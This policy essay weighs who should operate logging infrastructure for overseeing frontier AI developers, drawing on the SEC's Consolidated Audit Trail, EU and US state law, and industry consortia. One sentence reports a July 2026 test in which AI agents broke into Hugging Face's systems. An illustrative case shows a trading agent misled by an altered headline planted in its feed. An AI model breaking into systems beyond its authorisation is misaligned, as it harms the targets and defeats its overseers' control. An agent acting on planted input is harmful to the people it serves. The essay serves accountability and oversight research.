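# Who Should Operate the Logging Infrastructure That Oversees Frontier AI Developers

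## The records at issue and the securities audit trail

Frontier developers are the companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems routinely record which version of a model answered a request, what the request contained, which other programs the model called and what those programs returned. Engineers use these records to find faults and control costs. Regulators, auditors and accident investigators want them so they can establish, after something has gone wrong, what a model did, on whose instructions and with whose approval.

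Proposals to use such records for oversight go back several years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone who was not present can retrace what happened. Several jurisdictions have since required logging by law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and a Chinese framework that requires operators of large models to log system and user activity. It finds that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions.

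A duty to keep logs does not settle who should run the logging system. The choice is awkward because the companies whose conduct is being recorded are also best placed to record it.

### What a frontier developer can record

Engineers call the raw data telemetry and sort it into logs, traces and metrics. As *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), on the blog Asimov's Addendum, explains, a log is a structured entry about an event, such as a content filter firing. A trace follows one request through every step of its processing. A metric is a measurement, such as the average response time. Metrics are easy to share and reveal little about any one person, but investigators can't identify the request that caused an accident from an average, so they depend on logs and traces.

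To decide who should hold which records, it is more useful to sort them by what they document. Deployment records state which model version ran where, from when, and with which safeguards and approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates their use with an invented bank whose chatbot steers a mortgage customer towards a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was answering in that channel at that moment, which prompt templates and settings were active, how far the rollout had gone, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, with no single timeline. Deployment records contain little information about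 individual users, so a developer can show them to an outsider with less risk to privacy than any other kind of record, although they may still reveal commercial secrets.

Usage records contain the requests that users and software sent to a model, along with the model's responses and actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the deployer, the company that runs the model and serves it to users, can in principle see every input and output but may choose not to store them. Some cloud providers promise customers that they keep no logs, though they still screen incoming requests for abuse. At the time of the paper, Google's version of this promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. A developer that keeps usage records can store summaries, samples or everything. If the developer has contracted not to record a conversation, even an independent operator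 of the logging system cannot preserve it.

The third kind is the transcript, the step-by-step record of one model run. It includes the model's actions and, where the developer keeps it, the text in which the model reasons before acting. Transcripts of customers' sessions overlap with usage records, but those of internal use and safety tests involve no customer and may come from an unreleased model. Outsiders increasingly ask to see this material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover internal deployment, information security and the developer's own safety decisions as well as the public product. The reasoning text needs careful handling as evidence. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank an agent's stated reasons and confidence as "management representation", the auditor's term for what a company's managers say about themselves,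 and place it below records from outside the agent.

### One agent task and the entries it leaves

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, often by calling other software. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional agent that trades shares. On Day 1, the agent reads a headline in its news feed that someone has altered to read "NVDA upgraded", and it stores the belief that the outlook for NVIDIA, the chip maker, is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss prompts a review. The table lists what the reviewers would look for. Its last column assumes that the trading firm rents the underlying model from a frontier developer.

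| Entry | What it holds in the example | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped input | The Day 1 headline, its feed and its arrival time | The trading firm; the news supplier has the unaltered original |
| Memory | The agent's favourable view of NVIDIA, with the day it was saved (Day 1) and the days the agent drew on it (Days 3 and 5) | The trading firm |
| Message between agents | The note in which an analyst agent passes the belief to a trader agent | The trading firm |
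| Model version and configuration | The model and prompt versions behind each order | The developer for the model, the firm for the prompts |
| Reasoning and confidence | The Day 3 thesis that the upgrade signals a rise, held at 90% confidence | The trading firm, and the developer if it keeps usage records |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order, the belief behind it and the check against the agent's mandate | The trading firm |
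| Human approval | The approval that released the Day 5 order | The trading firm |
| External record | A broker's statement showing 2,800 shares, against the agent's own count of 3,000 | The broker |

The missing 200 shares are detectable only because the broker keeps its own records. Likewise, a reviewer can show that the headline was false only by checking with the supplier. Ren and colleagues add another test, rerunning the Day 5 decision with and without the headline to see whether the agent still buys. Reviewers can use that test only if the developer can still run the same version of the model.

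Even this small task leaves entries with four companies. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes the same difficulty in lending, where one agent fetches documents, another reasons over them and a third assembles the outcome. Separate records of each model call do not explain the decision. The paper proposes capturing evidence whenever one agent passes a message to the next, then joining the records afterwards. However, none of the trading-agent studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

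### The jobs inside the word "operate"

To operate a logging system is to do several jobs at once, and nothing forces one organisation to do them all.

The company running the model has to create the records under every arrangement, because the inputs and outputs appear on its machines. An outside body can inspect the recording software, test it or demand that the company switch it on, but it cannot create the records itself.

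Someone has to set the log format, which means deciding what counts as an event, which fields each entry must contain and how entries refer to one another. The format determines whether anyone can later join the records of two companies. Legislators have mostly not set one. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs but doesn't specify a format for an agent's session. A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is more specific. For critical actions that an AI takes on its own initiative, it requires the log to record who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result.

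Whoever stores the records has custody of them, meaning physical and legal possession. The custodian can lose, alter or delete entries, or have them stolen. Technical measures reduce the need to trust the custodian. Ojewale and colleagues propose storage that lets users add entries but not remove them. A developer can also give someone else a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the record does. The recipient can then detect tampering without reading the contents. A hash does not protect against a developer that never wrote the entry.

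The power to grant access to records is separate from custody of them. Chan and colleagues divide access by detail and by quantity. A reader might receive only statistics, individual records with the users' identities removed, or the full records. That reader might be allowed to browse everything, run approved searches, or see only specific records after giving a compelling reason. For requests about identifiable users, Chan and colleagues suggest that a third-party adjudicator might have to give approval, which would take the decision away from both the company and the investigator.

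Reading the records takes staff, computing power and expertise, and more detailed records require more of all three. A regulator entitled to see every record gains little if it has nobody to review them. Whoever pays for the system also usually gains influence over how large it becomes.

These jobs could be assigned in four ways. Developers could keep all of them except reading and hand over records when a regulator asks. A consortium owned and governed jointly by the developers or their peers could set one format and run one store for all of them. A body that the developers do not control, whether a public agency, a non-profit or a licensed private firm, could do the same. Or the jobs could be deliberately divided so that, for example, developers store the records, an outside body holds the hashes and sets the format, and a regulator decides who reads the records.

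### Why the securities markets built a shared log

The US stock market has long used one of these options. An investor who wants to buy shares gives an order to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. The broker-dealer may send the order to an exchange, a private trading venue or another broker-dealer. Along the way, firms may split, change or cancel the order, or combine it with others. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the whole market. Below it, the exchanges and an association called FINRA act as self-regulatory organisations (SROs), which by law police their own members.

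For decades these regulators worked from scattered records. They sent broker-dealers questionnaires on blue paper, which they replaced in the late 1980s with electronic blue sheets. In *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release adopting the rule behind the present system, the SEC described the limits of the blue sheets. They covered only completed trades, so they left out cancelled orders, and for most trades they gave the date but not the time. To reconstruct one day's trading in one security, staff might have to send hundreds of requests and wait days or weeks for full answers. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

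Cancelled orders matter because some kinds of market manipulation depend on them. In spoofing, a trader places orders without intending to complete them, in order to mislead others about demand, and cancels them once the price has moved. A file of completed trades does not include these cancelled orders.

FINRA's Order Audit Trail System, which its predecessor set up under a 1996 settlement with the SEC, was a better tool. It followed orders as well as trades, and by 2011 it covered all exchange-listed stocks. But it took reports only from broker-dealers and not from exchanges, it left out options, and it identified the broker-dealer handling an order but not the customer behind it. FINRA tried to make up for the missing exchange reports by matching its data against data from exchanges it had agreements with. Between November 2011 and February 2012, it could not match about 2% of the data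 on exchange orders. In some cases, one broker reported sending an order to another, the second did not report receiving it, and neither corrected the discrepancy. The SEC could not look at the system directly and had to ask for extracts.

After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, SEC staff could not use this patchwork of audit trails to reconstruct accurately which orders had been waiting in the market that day. Later that month, the SEC proposed what became Rule 613. The final rule, adopted in 2012, required the SROs to jointly design, build and run a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SROs declared it complete in 2024.

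### Who does what in the CAT

The SROs own the CAT in equal shares through a company set up for the purpose, and each has one vote on its governing board, the Operating Committee. A contractor, FINRA's subsidiary FINRA CAT, operates the system. In November 2026, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC proposed to take over ownership and operation from the 29 exchanges and associations that now share them. It is accepting comments until January 25, 2027. The existing arrangement remains in force, but its future is uncertain.

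The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the rest of the division of labour. Broker-dealers and exchanges create the records and report them. The SROs publish detailed technical specifications for the format, within limits set by Rule 613. Authorised staff at the SEC and the SROs may read the data only for regulatory purposes. The SROs and the broker-dealers that execute trades share the cost under a funding formula. The CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?* states that this formula permits no billing of CAT fees after March 2028. Broker-dealers have no vote in running the system, although they report to it and help fund it.

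The CAT no longer identifies customers by name. The original plan was to collect personal details such as social security numbers and birth dates. The SEC narrowed that requirement in stages, and in January 2026 it ended all collection of customer and account information. Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers using a coded identifier, but they have to ask the broker-dealer who the customer is.

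### One order from customer to execution

The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Tech Specs Reporting Scenarios* (2025) includes a basic case in which an order passes between two brokers before an exchange executes it. The reports look roughly as follows, with invented identifiers.

1. A customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A records the time, the terms and the customer's code, and labels the order A-17.
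2. Broker A passes the order to Broker B. It reports the time, the name of Broker B and a routing label, R-1, that travels with the order.
3. Broker B reports receiving R-1 from Broker A and gives the order its own label, B-52.
4. Broker B sends the order to an exchange under a new routing label, R-2, and reports having done so. The exchange reports that R-2 has arrived.
5. The exchange finds a seller and reports the execution, with its time, price and size.

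All these reports must reach the central repository by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day. FINRA CAT then links them. R-1 appears in both brokers' reports, and R-2 appears in Broker B's and the exchange's, so the software can connect A-17 to B-52 and B-52 to the execution. It gives the finished sequence a single identifier. The SROs' plan calls this a daisy chain. If the customer had cancelled the order halfway through, the last link would have been the cancellation instead of the execution.

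No one in the chain needs to see all of it. The exchange does not need to know who the customer is, and Broker A does not need to follow what happens inside Broker B's systems. The SEC first proposed that every order carry one identifier from start to finish and that every report arrive in real time. After comments, many about burden and cost, it accepted next-day reporting instead and let firms keep their own identifiers, provided that the repository could link them.

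### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

No published work appears to apply the CAT to frontier developers, so the comparison here is original and outsiders have not yet critiqued it. The closest precedents are narrower. Chan and colleagues mention that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, collects identifying information on large traders to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Ren and colleagues discuss order audit trails as records of what trading agents do, not as a model for governing AI logs.

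The resemblance is closest where an agent's work passes between companies. Records of the NVIDIA trade were spread across a developer, a trading firm, a news supplier and a broker, much as records of the 500-share order were spread across two brokers and an exchange. In both cases, an investigator has to join records that no single party holds, using labels that appear on each side of a handover. The 2012 compromise suggests that companies can keep their own internal systems as long as they agree on what to record at the boundary. Having a record on each side also provides a check. If Broker B fails to report, Broker A's report has no match, and the regulator knows to ask Broker B. When an AI agent books a flight or places an order, the company that receives the request can provide the same check by keeping its own record.

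The CAT's central technique, comparing different parties' records of the same event, is of little use when a developer tests an unreleased model on its own computers. There may be no second party, in which case no one else's records would reveal that the developer had failed to record a transcript. A shared database would hold only what the developer chose to submit. Inspecting the recording process itself is therefore more important for these internal records, which include much of the evidence about the most capable systems.

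The institutions differ too. The CAT's 29 owners each have a legal duty to police the broker-dealers that report to it. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers and no equivalent of an SRO, so a consortium of developers would consist of the companies under scrutiny. The CAT also serves one national regulator and the bodies beneath it. AI developers sell across borders and face separate logging rules in jurisdictions including the EU and China, whose authorities may not accept a common custodian.

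The records also differ in content. A report to the CAT is a set of fixed fields, such as time, price and size, and software can reject an entry that lacks one. A transcript may run to many pages of prose, code and tool output. Software can confirm that the text arrived intact, but not that the reasoning in it explains the action. As Ren and colleagues put it, an order audit trail still shows what an agent ordered, "but no longer why". They cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, on which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Better models may improve on those figures. Even so, the hardest part of running a CAT for AI would be interpreting the records, whereas much of the work in the securities version is linking them.

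Volume is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC. AI records differ more in how much each one can reveal. More than a billion people use these systems, and they write to them about their health, work and families. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents come to act for people in most of their affairs, information about the agents will amount to information about the people, and that governments or deployers could abuse it for surveillance. The SEC eased a milder version of this worry by removing names and addresses from the CAT, but the contents of a chatbot conversation may be enough to identify the person who wrote it even after the name is removed.

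## The case for leaving the records with developers

Private conversations are least likely to reach more readers if no one copies them. A chatbot's developer already has the text on its own machines, with or without oversight. If a consortium or agency collected it too, thieves would have a second store to attack, and a richer one, because a single break-in could expose the users of every developer. If developers keep the records and answer requests, only the material relevant to an inquiry leaves the company, and the developer can delete the rest on schedule. The CAT backed away from collecting customers' names, which the broker-dealers already had, and this lends the argument some support.

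Developers also know what their records mean. An agent's log depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and engineers keep revising both the model and the harness. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer can add a field to its logs on the day it adds a feature, but an outside body would first have to consult everyone who uses the format.

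The EU's attempt to write technical standards for AI shows how long such consultation can take. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Those standards cover far more than logs, but if a logging format also took three years to agree, about ten major models would be released before it was ready.

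That argument is weaker for the basic fields. Gomez and colleagues judge that core logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. An outsider could probably define the fields for time, model version and human approval once and expect them to last through many releases. There is less agreement about what else to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. If that is right, a regulator that set a permanent format now would choose the wrong one, but developers left to themselves are also recording the wrong things.

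The remaining argument is that the law can control records while developers keep them. A legislature can require a company to keep a record, produce it on request and pay a penalty if it doesn't, as tax law does with company accounts. Nobody has to build a database, which is a considerable advantage given how far the CAT has overrun its original cost estimate. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States take this approach.

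### The EU's logging articles

The EU's AI Act places its logging duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, such as banks or hospitals, which use the systems in their work. The duties cover only high-risk systems, meaning those with listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and those that act as safety components in regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk just because it is powerful.

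The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events throughout their life, covering those relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring the systems in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database, and leaves the choice of fields open for other high-risk systems. Logs for biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

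Articles 18 to 26 supplement this capability with duties to keep and produce records. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 21 gives authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes a matching duty for deployers to keep logs.

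The words "under their control" matter to frontier developers because their models are often built into someone else's product. If a bank adapts a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants, for example, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the duty to keep logs. The developer of the assistant must supply technical documentation, warn of known failure modes and give access for testing. But Article 19 does not bind the developer, so how long it keeps its own copy of the exchanges depends on its policy or its contract with the bank. The developer doesn't even have to help the bank if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

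None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for safety components. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The same regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against the largest developers. When one company makes both the model and the product built on it, such as its own chatbot, the AI Office is now generally the only enforcer. Article 75a allows the Office to order the company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records and seal them. A company that obstructs an inspection or ignores a formal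 demand for information faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

These powers are the best legal evidence for leaving custody with developers, because they let a regulator order records preserved without holding them itself. The article does not require a suspected breach for a retention order, so the AI Office could issue one before anything goes wrong. But the office cannot recover records that a developer deleted before the order. Its officials may also enter premises only in the EU, and several of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

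### The EU code of practice

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the office can evaluate the models, demand information about them and impose sanctions.

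The code's transparency chapter is open to every provider of a general-purpose model. Signatories fill in a standard form describing the model's design, training and permitted uses. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI code* explains that they must keep earlier versions as well as the current one. According to Freshfields, Measure 1.3 requires them to protect this documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidents better than deliberate changes by the developer.

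A second chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to Measure 10.1 of the second chapter for the extra documentation these models need, including how the developer evaluated the model and tried to make it misbehave. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also keep detailed records of their work on safety and risk.

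### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but Glassman notes in *California's SB 53* that they must explain the redactions and keep the text they removed.

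The state also receives reports directly. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Developers write these reports themselves and keep the underlying logs. SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to obtain the logs, so the Attorney General, who enforces the law, would have to seek them through an investigation or a lawsuit. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, records that the bill's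 backers dropped them to address opponents' concerns.

Two similar laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A developer with a seriously damaging record might choose to withhold it and risk the penalty. Illinois's SB 315 does more to check what developers report. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits will give an outside auditor a regular reason to ask for a developer's records.

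The EU and California rules set very different retention periods.

| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period | Who can demand it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | A provider's automatic logs from a high-risk system | Six months | The competent authority, on a reasoned request | Osborne Clarke |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer's copy of those logs | Six months | The competent authorities, with which deployers must cooperate | European Commission |
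| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Ten years after it goes on the market | National authorities | Osborne Clarke |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | Ten years after the model's release | The AI Office | A&O Shearman |
| EU code, safety chapter | Records of safety and risk management | Ten years | The AI Office | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
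| California's SB 53 | Text redacted from published safety documents | Five years | The Attorney General, when enforcing the law | Glassman |

The longest retention periods apply to documents that a developer writes about its own systems. The raw logs, which could be used to check those documents, must be kept for six months, and only for high-risk systems. Ten years after a release, an investigator could still read a developer's assessment of its model's risks but find that every transcript behind it was gone. The EU's logging articles also do not cover tests of unreleased models, such as the July 2026 run in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

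Lawmakers could close these gaps and still leave every file with its developer. They would need to name transcripts and usage records explicitly and set a longer minimum retention period. But keeping records longer reduces privacy, and Article 19 already allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum.

### Electronic blue sheets

Securities regulators have decades of experience with records that stay at the firm. US law requires broker-dealers to keep prescribed books and records and to give the SEC copies on demand. Broker-dealers answer requests for trading data in a fixed format, the electronic blue sheets, which the SEC wrote into its rules in 2001. According to the SEC's concept release, a broker-dealer trading for itself reports the security, date, quantity, price, account and trading venue, and identifies the parties on each side. For a customer's trade, it adds personal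 details, including the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer.

The blue sheet system's common format lets staff combine answers from many firms, and firms send personal details only when a regulator asks for them. Regulators still need this older system alongside the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), because they use blue sheets and manual requests to learn who placed an order.

The SEC can also use blue sheets to follow one trader across several firms. Anyone whose trades in exchange-listed securities reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC issues an identification number, the trader gives it to each of its brokers, and the SEC can then ask those brokers for all the activity under that number. A regulator could likewise give each of the heaviest users of AI agents a number that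 every developer attaches to that user's logs.

The best-known weakness of the blue sheets is that they omit orders, routes and cancellations. This is a result of how the form is designed, not of who holds the records. Broker-dealers have to record cancelled orders too, but the form does not include them. An AI equivalent could cover attempted actions as well as completed ones, so that an investigator would see the tool call that a safeguard blocked or the run that an engineer stopped.

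Combining developers' answers is harder. The SEC has warned that unless two sources contain the same key fields in enough detail, regulators may be unable to link them accurately, and staff then have to match entries by hand. This will happen if each developer designs its own logs. *Agentic process evidence* offers an example of a common format, in which every session log must have its own identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a timed list of events. But the format makes it optional to record the identifier of any session that launched this one and the model that actually answered, and an investigator tracing a task through several agents would need both. Someone other than the individual developer therefore has to decide which fields are compulsory, even if each developer still stores its own logs.

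### Internal audit as a check on self-held records

A regulator that relies on requests also has to trust that the developer's answers are complete. No counterparty keeps records of a developer's internal runs, so any routine check on them has to come from inside the company or from someone the company lets in.

Large companies already have internal auditors for such checks. They examine whether the company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. Internal audit dates from the 1930s as a profession and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Gomez and colleagues set out how a frontier developer could use it. Some audits would test the model's behaviour, and others would examine who can approve a release or override a safeguard. Logging falls under what they call system-level audits, which examine whether controls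 work in live operation, including whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. An auditor could run agent tasks, note what the agents did, and then ask the logging team for that day's records without revealing which tasks were tests. Any missing entry would expose a fault that a review of written procedures would not.

Internal auditors can do this more easily than outsiders because the company risks less by giving them access. Gomez and colleagues find that technical material such as logs and code gives better assurance than policy documents, but also increases the risk of a leak. They suggest reducing that risk with tiered access, time limits, and clean rooms, which are controlled workspaces for examining sensitive material.

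Developers have accepted the general idea of such oversight. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found accountability measures in all of them. Under Commitment 8 of the EU code, signatories are to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and have the results reported to the board, but each company decides who does the checking. Gomez and colleagues found that developers mostly pay outsiders to test particular model capabilities or to certify their security. They saw little evidence of checks on company-wide controls or on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

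Internal auditors nevertheless work for the company they examine. Reporting directly to the board protects them from managers who dislike their findings, and a company can add outside specialists under an internal head of audit. Gomez and colleagues favour this arrangement for its flexibility, but accept that it may still raise more doubts about independence than a fully outsourced audit. They also cite earlier work on how hard it is to stay independent in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. If the founder dominates the board, reporting to it gives auditors little protection.

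Reporting to the board also does not bring an internal audit finding to anyone outside the company. Existing law offers a few ways for findings to reach outsiders. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and Article 75a lets the AI Office appoint its own independent experts and auditors. A regulator could go further by reading the internal audit reports and repeating a sample of the tests. Without an outside check of this kind, internal audit will still catch careless failures, such as unlogged tool calls or a retention period set too short, but it offers little protection when a company's leaders would prefer that the record did not exist.

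## The case for an industry consortium

Even a regulator with full access to one developer's logs would see only what happened on that developer's systems. Someone who wants help with a crime can divide the work among several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough of it to recognise the crime. A consortium could combine the companies' logs.

### One fraud spread over three models

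Suppose a fraudster wants a hospital to pay a supplier's invoices into the wrong bank account. Over two days, the fraudster uses assistants from three developers.

| When and where | What the fraudster asks for | How it looks to that developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Developer A | A list of the hospital's finance staff and its main suppliers | Sales research |
| Monday, Developer B | A letter from one of those suppliers announcing new bank details | Routine business correspondence |
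| Tuesday, Developer C | An agent to register a web address close to the supplier's and open an email account there | A small firm setting up its website, or possibly an imitation |

If a person splits a fraud against a hospital across several developers' models, each developer might reasonably allow the part it sees. A reviewer reading the developers' combined logs would see the same person study the hospital's payments, write messages posing as one of its suppliers, and then acquire an address resembling that supplier's. That would justify warning the hospital before it pays.

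An operator can join the three records only if they share an identifier. The CAT relies on routing labels that firms pass along with each order. Here the developers pass nothing to one another and the only link is the user, so the records need a common code for the user, like the CAT's coded customer identifier. Developers could derive this code from a phone number.

1. Each developer writes the user's phone number in an agreed form and hashes it.
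2. It sends the hash to a separate key-holder, which combines it with a secret key and returns a code. The same number always produces the same code.
3. The developer attaches the code to the usage records it submits.
4. The operator groups the records that share a code and sorts them by time.

The secret key is necessary because there are few enough phone numbers that a computer could otherwise hash them all and look up the match. The operator has the usage records but can't do this without the key. The key-holder could still do it, but has no access to the records.

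A fraudster with three phone numbers would get three codes, so the operator could not link the records. It could match on content instead, such as the hospital's name, but it would then need the text of everyone's conversations. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, and no developer would have a record of that use. A shared code would work best against fraudsters who reuse their details, and would make fraud somewhat more expensive for those who don't.

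The developers in this example might not need to pool all their logs. If they shared only requests they already found suspicious, Developers A and B would contribute nothing. But if Developer C became suspicious of the web address, it could circulate the user's code and ask the others to search their own logs, which would solve this case without a central store. A full pool helps further when no developer suspects anything, or when a developer would otherwise have deleted its records before anyone asked. This advantage is real but narrower than it first appears, and it requires a second copy of the conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

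### One format, shared costs and scarce expertise

A consortium would have other benefits even if it never detected fraud. Its members could agree on a common log format, which individual developers have little reason to create on their own. They could also share one set of tools for storing records and answering regulators, instead of each paying for its own. The securities industry made one such saving when FINRA retired its older order audit trail in September 2021, once the CAT's data was reliable enough to replace it, according to the SEC.

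The developers also employ many of the people who understand these records. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people planning a new industry body doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has the resources to test increasingly complex frontier models. A consortium could borrow engineers from its members and start work sooner than a new agency, which would have to recruit them.

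### What companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023, is the closest thing frontier developers have to a consortium. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information that members can share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, including details of likely attackers and their methods; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning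 for incidents.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the arrangement's first year, and the Forum used shared material to develop test datasets. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. Ordinary usage records are not one of the categories of information covered, although information about a known attacker might include extracts from them.

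Some members have since moved closer to sharing evidence about users. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes an April 2026 agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share intelligence about breaches of their terms of service and to exchange methods of detecting distillation, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs. Someone distilling several companies' models at once would present the same difficulty as the hospital fraudster.

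However, the Forum's leaders do not favour collecting everything. In June 2026, its executive director recommended to a congressional subcommittee prioritising "signal rather than volume", and argued for strengthening existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Storing every member's usage records would be a large departure from that approach.

The Forum's agreement also depends on trust between its members. Its 2026 brief warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. That is sensible advice for a group exchanging warnings, but a serious difficulty for a logging system meant for oversight. Members may become less candid if regulators can read the records, but records that regulators cannot read do little to hold anyone to account.

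In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an alliance of companies working against online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern, a programme for matching users across services. When a participating company finds an account that breaks its child-safety rules, it can upload a signal, such as the account's email address, its username or the hash of an image. Other participants check the signal against their own services, investigate any match and decide for themselves what to do. Lantern shows that competitors can match suspects without giving one another all their users' records. It is a better precedent for sharing Developer C's suspicion than for pooling every conversation.

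### Proposals for self-regulation

The prominent proposals for private AI governance do not call for a common store of usage records, but they supply several of the parts it would need.

In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues called for a collective effort to write free, widely accessible standards for audit trails. They also proposed that developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. They reasoned that no company wants to disclose its own failures while its competitors stay silent. A consortium could solve that problem by requiring every member to report its incidents.

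*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private governance bodies that a government authorises and oversees. Developers that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that such a body could also pass information between developers on matters such as usage monitoring, where sharing would save them effort but might break antitrust law if done directly. Extending that role from safety findings to usage records would be a natural but large step.

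Developers are now planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight.

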